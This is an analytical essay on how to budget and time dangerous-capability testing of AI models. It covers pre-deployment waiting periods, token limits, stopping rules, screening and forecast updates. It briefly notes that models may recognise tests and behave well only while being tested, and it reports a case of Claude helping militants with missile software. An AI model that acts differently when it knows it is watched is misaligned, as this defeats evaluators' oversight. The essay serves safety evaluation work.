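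Developers can allow for later improvements to a model by enlarging the safety buffer. Suppose new tools eventually lengthen a model's time horizon by half. If time horizons double every four months, that gain equals about 2.3 months of ordinary progress (4 × log₂ 1.5). A six-month buffer that leaves it out is really less than four months long.

Some information about a model comes only from real users after its release. Digital Trends cites a Washington Post report about militants in northern Yemen who used Claude to help write software for steering rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of their requests but answered others, and the group came back for advice after a guided rocket failed in a test. They did not succeed in developing the weapons. Testers could have measured Claude's programming ability before release but could hardly have predicted how a particular group would combine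 Claude's answers with physical experiments.

A company that controls access to a model can act on such information, and so can governments. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Nobody could suspend access to a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers. Even with full control, withdrawing a model helps mainly with harm that builds up gradually, because it would come too late if the first misuse were a catastrophe.

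Some companies release a model in stages, starting with trusted partners or strict limits on use. This can provide some of the information that real use would provide, while most decisions are still open. Large studies of how much AI helps novices don't need to be timed to releases. Because these studies are so expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to judge the overall risk from AI, then applying the findings to models of similar ability.

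### A weak test early or a strong test late

We can choose between stages using the earlier example, where safeguards cost 10, a disaster costs 100, and 10% of models are dangerous. A test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate is worth 6.3 if we run it before any harm occurs, and 6.3 − 8*f* if a fraction *f* of the harm has already occurred.

Suppose that 30% of the harm from a dangerous model would happen before its public release. The company can run the test with 80% sensitivity just before release, or run a test before internal use, when elicitation is less complete and sensitivity is only 65%. It can also run both. The table assumes that the two tests make independent errors and that the company keeps any safeguards it adopts because of the early test.

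| Tests | Expected loss per model | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 0 |
| Before public release only | 6.10 | 3.90 |
| Before internal use only | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| Both | 4.18 | 5.82 |

The early test is worth more here, even though it misses 35% of dangerous models and the late test misses 20%. It would be the better choice whenever more than about 17% of the harm comes before release. That share is probably lower for a model that might help novices make weapons, so the late test should be funded first in that case, but the early test should be funded first for a model that might sabotage its developer's research.

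Running both the early and late tests is best if they are cheap. The late test adds 0.87 to the value of the early one, so a company that has already tested before internal use should test again only if the second test costs less than that. If both tests miss the same abilities, the second adds even less. Testers can get more from the second test by changing the elicitation instead of rerunning the same tasks.

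Nobody has measured what share of the harm from AI models occurs before release. That share has probably risen, because companies now use their strongest models extensively for research and sometimes keep them in-house for months before release.

### The proposal for a 60-to-90-day wait

Companies could test more thoroughly before internal use if a rule made them all wait. Amodei (2026) proposed such a rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of an outline for US legislation. Lifland (2026) reproduces the main passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company with a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start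 training a new frontier model or start using one internally.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Amodei mainly wants to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one, and the extra testing time is partly a by-product. In principle, a company could let the model write marketing copy or review contracts during the wait.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The developer would send an auditor a checkpoint's hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency,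 for example to deploy a corrected model against a harmful one.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that it creates fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and startups can't, and that it would not work for the many small custom models businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. In September he had already said that safety was up to developers, and told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

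The objection about fixed costs applies to some extent to mandatory audits and risk assessments, depending on which companies have to do them. It applies less to the waiting period, which covers only frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A business that adapts a small model to process invoices would not have to wait, but a startup that trained a frontier model would, and with only one product it might find 90 days harder to survive than Anthropic would. Safety advocates have the opposite concern, that the wait would do little about the risks from small models that anyone can download and modify.

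Others think the wait is too short. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two.

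The delays are small because research continues with the previous model. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a model that is 60 days behind the newest has about a third less effective compute. These estimates all depend on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The length of the wait itself matters more to testers.

### What a fixed wait can reveal

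A 14-day wait includes ten business days, which is how long METR had for its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Sixty days would cover the EU's 20 business days and leave time to repeat tests that went wrong. METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so it would fit into 90 days but not 60.

Longer waits also help testers find rare failures. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. At 100 long runs a day with no failures, that limit is about 3% after one day and 0.3% after ten days.

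| Wait | Runs | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures | Possible failures in a million runs of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1,400 | 1 in 467 | about 2,140 |
| 60 days | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 90 days | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | about 330 |

A model could go 90 days without a failure in testing and still fail hundreds of times once staff start using it widely. Doing ten times as many runs a day would help as much as waiting ten times as long, so a 14-day wait with generous access could reveal more rare failures than a 90-day wait with shared, capped access.

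If a problem appears only after an agent has worked on a project for a month, testers can't find it in a 14-day wait, however many copies they run. In 60 days they could watch it happen, change the set-up and try once more. The hash proposal predicts more problems that develop slowly as models gain longer memories and work in large groups, and therefore suggests lengthening the wait.

Waiting, for any length of time, is much less useful if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them. The runs in the table then show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test, and more runs only make testers more confident in a false result. Waiting also cannot reveal abilities that depend on tools nobody has built yet.

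Someone also has to use the wait to test the model. A company could leave the model idle for 60 days, or give outsiders access only in the last week, and still obey the rule. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's earlier proposal to place outside evaluators permanently inside each company, where they would examine the training process as well as finished models. They could begin testing on the first day of a wait, or before it. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A rule that sets a minimum wait should therefore also set the date by which outside testers get access and how many runs they can make.

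## How to divide a testing budget

Testers who can make 6,000 runs during a 60-day wait still have to decide which tasks to run, how often to repeat each one, and how long the model may work on it. Runs are usually limited by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Running 100 tasks 20 times each with a limit of 2.5 million tokens can use as many tokens as running each task once with a limit of 50 million. The first plan measures the score much more precisely, but if a model needs 30 million tokens to break into a network, only the second plan can detect that ability.

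Testers have to make such choices because testing is expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Leading models can cost far more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single task on one software benchmark cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and its scaffold.

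### Which level of danger to test

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats testing as a search along a scale of danger. Let *y* be a level on that scale and *y*ₜ the highest level that the best AI model can reach at time *t*. Each test can detect an ability at one level, and tests above *y*ₜ never detect anything. The sensitivity rate *r*(*y*) describes how good the tests are around level *y*. Over a small step of length Δ, the chance that they detect an ability the model has is about *r*(*y*) × Δ.

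The testers' estimate is the highest level at which the model passes a test. The estimate is no higher than *y* if the tests between *y* and *y*ₜ all miss, which has probability

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ

This is the formula for the probability that no event occurs over a period of time at a given hazard rate, with danger in place of time. If the threshold is at level *y*\*, testers miss the crossing with probability *F*(*y*\*).

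In the paper's main example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI models gain one level per period. Bova and colleagues compare two testing programmes, whose results match sensitivity rates of 2 and 0.5. They then let the rate fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if the testers had run out of money for harder tests. Finally they swap the two ranges, so that the tests are weak up to level 6 and good above it. The formula gives these results:

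| Rate up to level 6 | Rate above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Mean lag if testers find it, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | less than 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 12% | 2.17 |

A programme with a rate of 0.5 does fairly well if it keeps testing at every level, because it gets many chances to notice the crossing. Once the harder tests disappear, it misses the crossing 41% of the time. Its mean lag falls from 1.55 to 1.27, but only because the mean excludes the crossings it misses. A testing team that reports short lags should therefore also estimate how many crossings it has missed.

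The last two rows have a problem that the table doesn't show. With a rate of only 0.1 at the lower levels, the average estimate is about 1.1 when the true level reaches 5, so the testers would think models were far from the threshold when one crossed it.

### Splitting the money around a threshold

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests at the threshold. Based on their simulations, they warn against doing only one. If a team tests only near its current estimate of the frontier, its error grows over time, because the estimate is usually too low and the team then sets its next tests too low as well. If it tests only at the threshold, it can't see models approaching, and a long run of negative results may persuade funders that the threshold is far away.

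Suppose a team has a budget of six units of testing, and each unit raises the sensitivity rate by 1 over one level of danger. The threshold is still at 5, and a positive result at levels 3 to 5 would serve as a warning.

| How the team spends six units | Chance of a warning before the crossing | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Mean lag if found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over levels 0 to 5 | 91% | 100% | none found |
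| All on levels 5 to 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| Evenly over levels 0 to 10 | 70% | 5% | 1.40 |
| Half on levels 3 to 5, half on levels 5 to 7 | 95% | 5% | 0.56 |

The split budget is clearly better than spreading the tests evenly. It detects the crossing slightly later than a budget spent entirely above the threshold, and misses it more often, but it usually gives about 1.4 levels of warning. If models gain a level every four months, the company has nearly six months to prepare its safeguards. The split also helps if the threshold turns out to be too high and models become dangerous at level 4.

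In this framework, a team that starts late has to build the same tests in less time. If it wants three units above the threshold, it has to add a quarter of a unit a month when it starts a year ahead, but a whole unit a month when it starts three months ahead. Starting late also leaves it with fewer past results to use in deciding where to aim. Extra money may not help much by then, since people who can design good tests are scarce.

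Competition between developers can make test results misleading. In one simulation, investment in tests starts high, then dwindles as models become more valuable and companies hurry to release them. The early tests keep the estimate accurate until models exceed the capabilities those tests can measure, and then the error grows suddenly around the threshold. To outsiders, the danger would seem to have levelled off. A flat trend in test results is therefore reassuring only if testers have kept adding harder tests.

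### What a single scale of danger leaves out

The framework makes some strong assumptions, including that danger has only one dimension. Abilities often develop at very different speeds. METR found that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, and it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A team therefore needs a separate scale for each danger, but the framework doesn't explain how to divide money among them. A reasonable rule is to start with the danger for which a test result is most likely to change a decision. Bova and colleagues also note that the greatest risks may come from combinations of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception, which separate scales would miss.

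The framework also assumes that tests never give false positives. This is a serious omission because the estimate is the highest level detected, so one false positive can raise it. Suppose a team has ten tests above the threshold and each gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a safe model has a 40% chance of appearing to cross the threshold. Requiring a second positive result on the same test reduces that to about 2.5%. But a model that succeeds on 60% of attempts would pass twice in a row only 36% of the time, so the team would have to allow more attempts.

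A third assumption in the example is that a model's successors never pass a test it has failed, which probably makes gaps look worse than they are. Real successors often do pass such tests, so testers get another chance to notice a crossing even if they haven't added harder tests. This helps less if newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

Nobody has yet measured *r*(*y*) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that it couldn't be inferred from the published results. For now, the framework is useful for comparing ways to spend a budget, but its percentages don't describe any existing testing programme.

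### When the money runs out at the hard end

Evaluators usually cut long tasks first when a budget shrinks. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates the effect of these cuts using METR's original time-horizon data. Tasks that took people twice as long typically cost about twice as much to run. A full evaluation in the simulation ranges from tasks that a model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time, with the same number of tasks in each doubling of length.

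Let *b* and *u* be the difficulty of the easiest and hardest tasks, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a person needs. Let *n* be the number of tasks per doubling, and let *d* be the increase in difficulty that doubles the cost. The total cost is

*C* = (*nd*/ln 2) × (2^(*u*/*d*) − 2^(*b*/*d*))

Bova estimated *d* at about 1, which makes the cost proportional to the longest task's length minus the shortest's. A model with a time horizon of nine hours, whose odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 10% of 81-hour tasks, so a full evaluation uses tasks 1 to 81 hours long. With half the money, the team can test tasks up to 41 hours long. With a quarter it can test up to 21 hours, and with a tenth only up to nine hours, the model's time horizon.

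The simulation ran from 2025 to 2030 with a new evaluation every three months. The threshold was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, which is about 12 days of clock time or seven 40-hour working weeks. Bova compared two ways of turning the results into an estimate:

- **A fitted curve.** Testers fit METR's success curve to the tasks they ran and read the time horizon from it. This still detected the crossing promptly after large budget cuts.
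- **A weighted score.** Testers add up the success rates at each level of difficulty and give harder levels more weight. With anything much less than the full budget, this detected the crossing late and often missed it altogether.

The weighted score fails because a model gets no credit for tasks that nobody runs. In the nine-hour example, a team with a tenth of the budget drops every task above nine hours, and the model loses about 30% of its score though it is no less capable. A plain percentage has the opposite problem and rises from 50% to 73%, because only the easier tasks are left.

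The curve works better because easy tasks also provide information about a model's time horizon, and they cost much less to run. If a model completes a task with probability *p*, the information from one run is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50%. But under the assumptions of the nine-hour example, a dollar spent on tasks the model completes 90% of the time buys about three times as much information as a dollar spent on tasks it completes 50% of the time. A dollar spent on tasks it completes 10% of the time buys only a twenty-fifth as much as at 50%. These figures leave out the cost of writing tasks and timing people on them.

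This works only if the fitted curve has the right shape. Bova's simulation fitted the same kind of curve that it had used to generate its results, an advantage that may not exist in practice. *How to game the METR plot* gives a real example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its estimated time horizon was 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours.

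The curve is also unreliable if every task is far below the threshold. Suppose a model is exactly at Bova's threshold and the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours. On the same curve, it would complete about 95% of those tasks. If the test had 14 of them, the model would have a 47% chance of completing them all, in which case testers could hardly tell it from a much stronger model. A team with little money should fit a curve and use plenty of medium-length tasks, but also keep a few tasks close to the threshold.

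### When to stop repeating a test

After choosing the tasks, the team must decide how many times to repeat each one. Most evaluators fix the number in advance, so they keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free tool called optstop that sets this number during the evaluation. As AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains, the tool tracks the credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops sampling when this interval is narrow enough, or when more data no longer makes it much narrower. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

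*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop's default rule, which is to stop testing when the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. Optstop applies this rule to repetitions of a single task and to groups of tasks. A statistical model combines the tasks in a group, so the estimate for a task with few runs can also use information from the others.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten repetitions, and completed every planned run for comparison. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. Its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were 93 to 97% on tests with a continuous score and 59 to 84% on pass-or-fail tests. A detailed score carries more information than a pass or a fail, so testers who give partial credit may need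 fewer runs.

These savings probably won't carry over fully to tests of dangerous abilities. The pass-or-fail settings used question benchmarks such as MMLU with older models, and the others used a writing test. An evaluation with 30 long tasks and two repetitions has far less to cut. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

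Stopping early is most dangerous when a model succeeds rarely. If a tester starts with no view about the success rate and treats the runs as independent, the interval is less than five points wide after 68 straight failures. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance of failing 68 times in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. Under the same assumptions, stopping then requires 348 straight failures, and the chance of missing a 1% success rate drops to 3%. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, though Pilditch checked it separately.

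Measuring to a fixed precision can also take more runs than a decision requires. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model succeeds on more than 20% of attempts. If the true rate is 70%, a dozen independent runs will usually show that it is above 20%, whereas measuring it to within 2.5 points takes about 1,600. If the true rate is 22%, the team needs around 2,000 runs to be confident that it is above 20%. Testers should therefore concentrate their runs on the results closest to the company's threshold. If they check after every run, they need a stopping rule that allows for the repeated checks, because otherwise they will stop too often on a lucky streak.

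When the tasks in a test are a sample from a wide field, such as all the ways to attack a network, adding tasks makes the average score more reliable than repeating the same tasks does. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied systems that generate 64 answers and keep the best, and found that about three quarters of the variance in correctness came from differences between questions. If a dangerous-capability test had the same split, running each task ten times instead of once would reduce the variance of the average by 23%, while using ten times as many tasks would reduce it by 90%. If the team only wants to know the score on those particular tasks, repetition is enough.

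### Choosing the most informative tasks

Testers can also save by running fewer tasks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject and cites studies in which fewer than 20% of a benchmark's questions gave nearly the same result as the whole. The most flexible methods work like an adaptive school exam. The tester estimates the model's ability after each answer, then chooses the next question to improve that estimate as much as possible. If a model answers several hard questions correctly, the tester gives it few easy ones.

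Ndzomga tested a simpler rule on AI agents, keeping only tasks solved in 30 to 70% of earlier attempts. The rule cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70%, and the remaining tasks still ranked the agents well. The best small sets of tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable.

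That limits the rule's use for capability thresholds, because a company needs to know whether a model has reached a certain level, not just whether it ranks above its predecessor. The rule also discards every task that no earlier model has solved, although a new ability may first appear on those tasks. One of Ndzomga's benchmarks, SciCode, was so hard that only four of its 65 tasks fell within the 30 to 70% range. Ndzomga recommends small sets for routine comparisons and full evaluations when abilities change substantially.

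A related weakness of adaptive methods is that they need tasks of known difficulty, and AISI notes that these may not exist for a new safety test. Most also choose tasks based on how earlier models performed, and Ling and colleagues report that choosing at random can work about as well when a new model is much stronger than those models. Adaptive tests also take longer, because the tester has to wait for one result before choosing the next task. An outside team with ten days of access may do better to run all its tasks at once.

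### Cheap screening before deep study

A team can divide its budget between models or dangers by screening, which means running a quick test on all of them and saving the thorough test for those that look suspicious. Ling and colleagues describe the same idea for grading, where a cheap AI judge handles easy cases and passes uncertain ones to a better judge.

The earlier safeguard example, in which 10% of models are dangerous, shows when this is worthwhile. The thorough test has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. If every model gets it, the average loss is 5.7, including 2 for the test.

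Now add a screening test that costs 0.2 and is deliberately oversensitive. It flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. The team gives the thorough test only to the 45.5% of models that the screen flags, and the company adds safeguards only if both tests are positive. If the tests' errors are independent, the average loss per model is

- 0.2 for the screen,
- 0.455 × 2 = 0.9 for thorough tests,
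- 0.112 × 10 = 1.1 for safeguards, and
- 0.024 × 100 = 2.4 for dangerous models that either test misses.

The total is about 4.6, which is less than 5.7 even though more dangerous models get through. The saving comes from running fewer thorough tests and adding fewer unnecessary safeguards.

The result is very different if the screen has the same 10% false-alarm rate as the thorough test but finds only half of the dangerous models. A model that this screen flags has a 36% chance of being dangerous. A negative thorough test lowers that to 11%, which is still high enough that the company would add safeguards, so the thorough test is wasted. Even if the company skips the thorough test, the total is 6.6, which is worse than giving every model the thorough test without a screen. A false alarm from a screen only leads to more testing, but a dangerous model that passes is not tested again. Teams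 should therefore set the screen's alarm threshold low, and give the thorough test to a few randomly chosen models that passed, to find out how many dangerous models the screen misses.

### What a token limit hides

Ending each run sooner can hide what a model is able to do, though it is the most tempting way to save money. AISI published several studies of this problem in 2026. Working with the security company Irregular, it found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cybersecurity tests usually allowed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cybersecurity suite only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

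Token limits affect the longest tasks most. If a task takes people twice as long, an agent needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens to solve it. A fixed limit therefore allows full attempts at short tasks but cuts off attempts at long ones, which tend to be the ones that matter for a capability threshold. Testers who see only the score can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

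AISI found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the most capable models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about two hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. If that trend held, a team using the lower limit would measure a 14-hour time horizon about 13 months later than a team using the higher one, and that delay could use up an entire safety buffer.

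The token limit also changes the apparent pace of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. If time horizons double every 4.7 months with the lower limit, they would double every 2.9 months with the higher one, growing 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. A forecaster who combines results from tests with different limits could mistake the effect of a larger token budget for faster progress.

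Extra tokens don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit several answers. In half of the runs, they told the models whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
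|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the new limit, which was only about a third higher, so the small gain there doesn't show that they had reached their best. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual limit, so a higher one would waste money. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar difference within cybersecurity. Larger budgets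 raised success on a test of offensive skills, but on a defensive one the agent often used the extra budget for more searches after it had missed the important clue.

How testers divide the tokens also affects the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten shorter attempts solved 61% of questions at least once, compared with 42% for one long attempt using the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath the difference was only three percentage points, and the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. Testers should also consider what an attacker would know. A hacker can see whether an exploit worked, so telling the model when it has succeeded is realistic in a hacking test. It is less realistic for tasks where the answer is hard to check.

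### Choosing a limit and paying for it

Fixed limits are cheap and make results easy to compare. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed level of spending sufficient for most purposes if models stop improving at a fairly low level of spending, but less useful if they keep improving as spending rises. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), from the team behind Terminal-Bench, calls any single limit arbitrary. It recommends setting a well-justified minimum and checking whether the conclusions change with a larger budget.

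The right maximum number of tokens depends on who might misuse the model. A novice with a cheap subscription may never use 50 million tokens on one attack, but a government could use far more. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents' solutions kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though each tenfold increase eventually helped less than the one before. Prices also fall, so a criminal group may be able to afford next year what only a government can afford this year.

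When the token limit is high, failed runs use most of the tokens, because a run can end as soon as the model succeeds. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks within 2.5 million tokens each. Letting it continue on the other 40 up to 50 million each could take another 1.9 billion tokens. The team could instead continue ten of the 40, chosen at random, with a quarter of those tokens. If the model would solve a fifth of the failed tasks with the higher limit, there is an 89% chance that it solves at least one of the ten, and the team then knows it should continue the rest. If it would solve only one in 20, the chance is 40%, so ten failures would not prove that 2.5 million tokens was enough.

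*EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent partway through a task and predicts whether it would have succeeded. This could save a lot on routine comparisons. It is risky for testing dangerous abilities, because a predictor trained on runs with a low token limit has no examples of a model recovering after 20 million tokens. Testers could use it to decide which runs to continue first, as long as they also continue some that it predicts will fail.

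Cutting needless repetitions can free up budget for longer runs. If optstop saved 81% of a team's runs, the same budget would cover runs about five times as long. At its lowest measured saving, 57%, they could be a little over twice as long. A team that already runs each task once doesn't have this option. If the team has 30 long tasks and 500 million tokens, it could give each task about 17 million, or choose ten tasks at random and give each 50 million. The second plan leaves a wide margin of error. But if the tasks are like The Last Ones and need at least 30 million tokens, the first plan would produce 30 failures however capable the model was.

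## Forecasting now, repeatedly or later

A forecasting team can make one careful forecast now, make rougher ones every few months, or wait for better evidence or cheaper AI forecasters. The choice depends on how long a forecast stays useful, and recent forecasts about AI haven't stayed useful for long.

### How quickly forecasts have aged

In August 2025, 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, so progress that was expected to take four to five years took 13 months. 80,000 Hours' article doesn't specify which tier the forecast covered, but it was far too low either way.

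Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. A March forecast that this model would score below 80% would have been right on the standard set-up but wrong on the adapted one, so forecasters should specify the set-up as well as the test.

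A forecaster can also get a trend right but misjudge how two measurements relate. Redwood Research expected models' time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The ratio now seems to be about 20, and Redwood thinks it could plausibly exceed 100. If time horizons double every four months, a fivefold error equals about nine months of progress. The mistake was easy to identify because Redwood had published its predictions.

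The *AI 2027* scenario's predictions about technology seem to have held up better than its predictions about institutions and public opinion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges the scenario's section on coding in early 2026 to be accurate. The section on mid-2026 did worse. It described China consolidating its AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened, and a leading American company secure enough to resist cybercrime syndicates, though the scenario's creators think no company is that secure yet. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI.

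Vague forecasts go out of date more slowly but are less useful. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Nothing since contradicts this, but a company couldn't have used it to decide whether to prepare for such agents in 2027 or 2033.

### Four revisions in eleven months

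The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly and usually explains why. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. The table shows the four revisions, including the changes for Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group.

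| Published | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | full automation of coding three to five years later | a smaller assumed speed-up of AI research before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier dates | new methods based on coding speed and revenue |
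| November 2026 | Lifland's median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Much of the April revision came from small changes in the assumptions. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to four. With steady growth, this brings a milestone forward by 1.5 months for every doubling still needed, so a milestone two doublings away moves by three months and one 12 doublings away moves by 18. Long forecasts are therefore especially likely to need large revisions. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At the faster pace, this brings automated coding forward by another six months.

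In December, the group moved its dates later partly because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. If METR's November assessment of Anthropic is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. So the December revision seems to have moved an important assumption in the wrong direction. But the milestones in the table haven't been reached yet, so nobody can say which set of dates will be closest.

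News about a forecast can be out of date within months. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), based on a report in The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo's group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s rather than 2027. By early April, Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028.

### Annual, quarterly or event-driven updates

A simple model shows how much a team gains from updating more often. Suppose the median date that the evidence supports moves unpredictably, with a standard deviation of six months per quarter. This is a random walk whose variance grows by 12 square months each month. If a team updates every *T* months, the mean squared error caused by the forecast's age is

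12 × *T*/2 = 6*T*

The team could instead update whenever the supported median has moved *d* months from the published one. For a random walk, updates occur every *d*²/12 months on average, and the mean squared error is *d*²/6, a third of what a fixed schedule with the same number of updates would give.

| When the team updates | Average updates per year | Typical error from age |
|---|---|---|
| every December | 1 | 8.5 months |
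| after a move of 12 months | 1 | 4.9 months |
| every quarter | 4 | 4.2 months |
| after a move of six months | 4 | 2.4 months |

One well-timed forecast update a year is nearly as good as four on fixed dates. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts have moved more than this model assumes, and the errors would grow in proportion.

Event-driven updating only works if the team can tell cheaply when its forecast has moved, which is easier if the forecast is a formula with few inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* contains one. Let *U* be how many times faster AI makes programmers today, *A* the speed-up at which coding counts as automated, and *d* the doubling time of *U* − 1. The number of months left is

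*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August were *U* = 2, *A* = 20 and a doubling time *d* of 5 months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for an unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which brings the date forward to November 2027. A team could recalculate the date in minutes when new data arrive, and repeat the full analysis only if it moves by more than six months.

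Fixed schedules often slip. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but more than four months passed between the second and third while staff worked on other publications and changes to the model. It published the fourth on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment.

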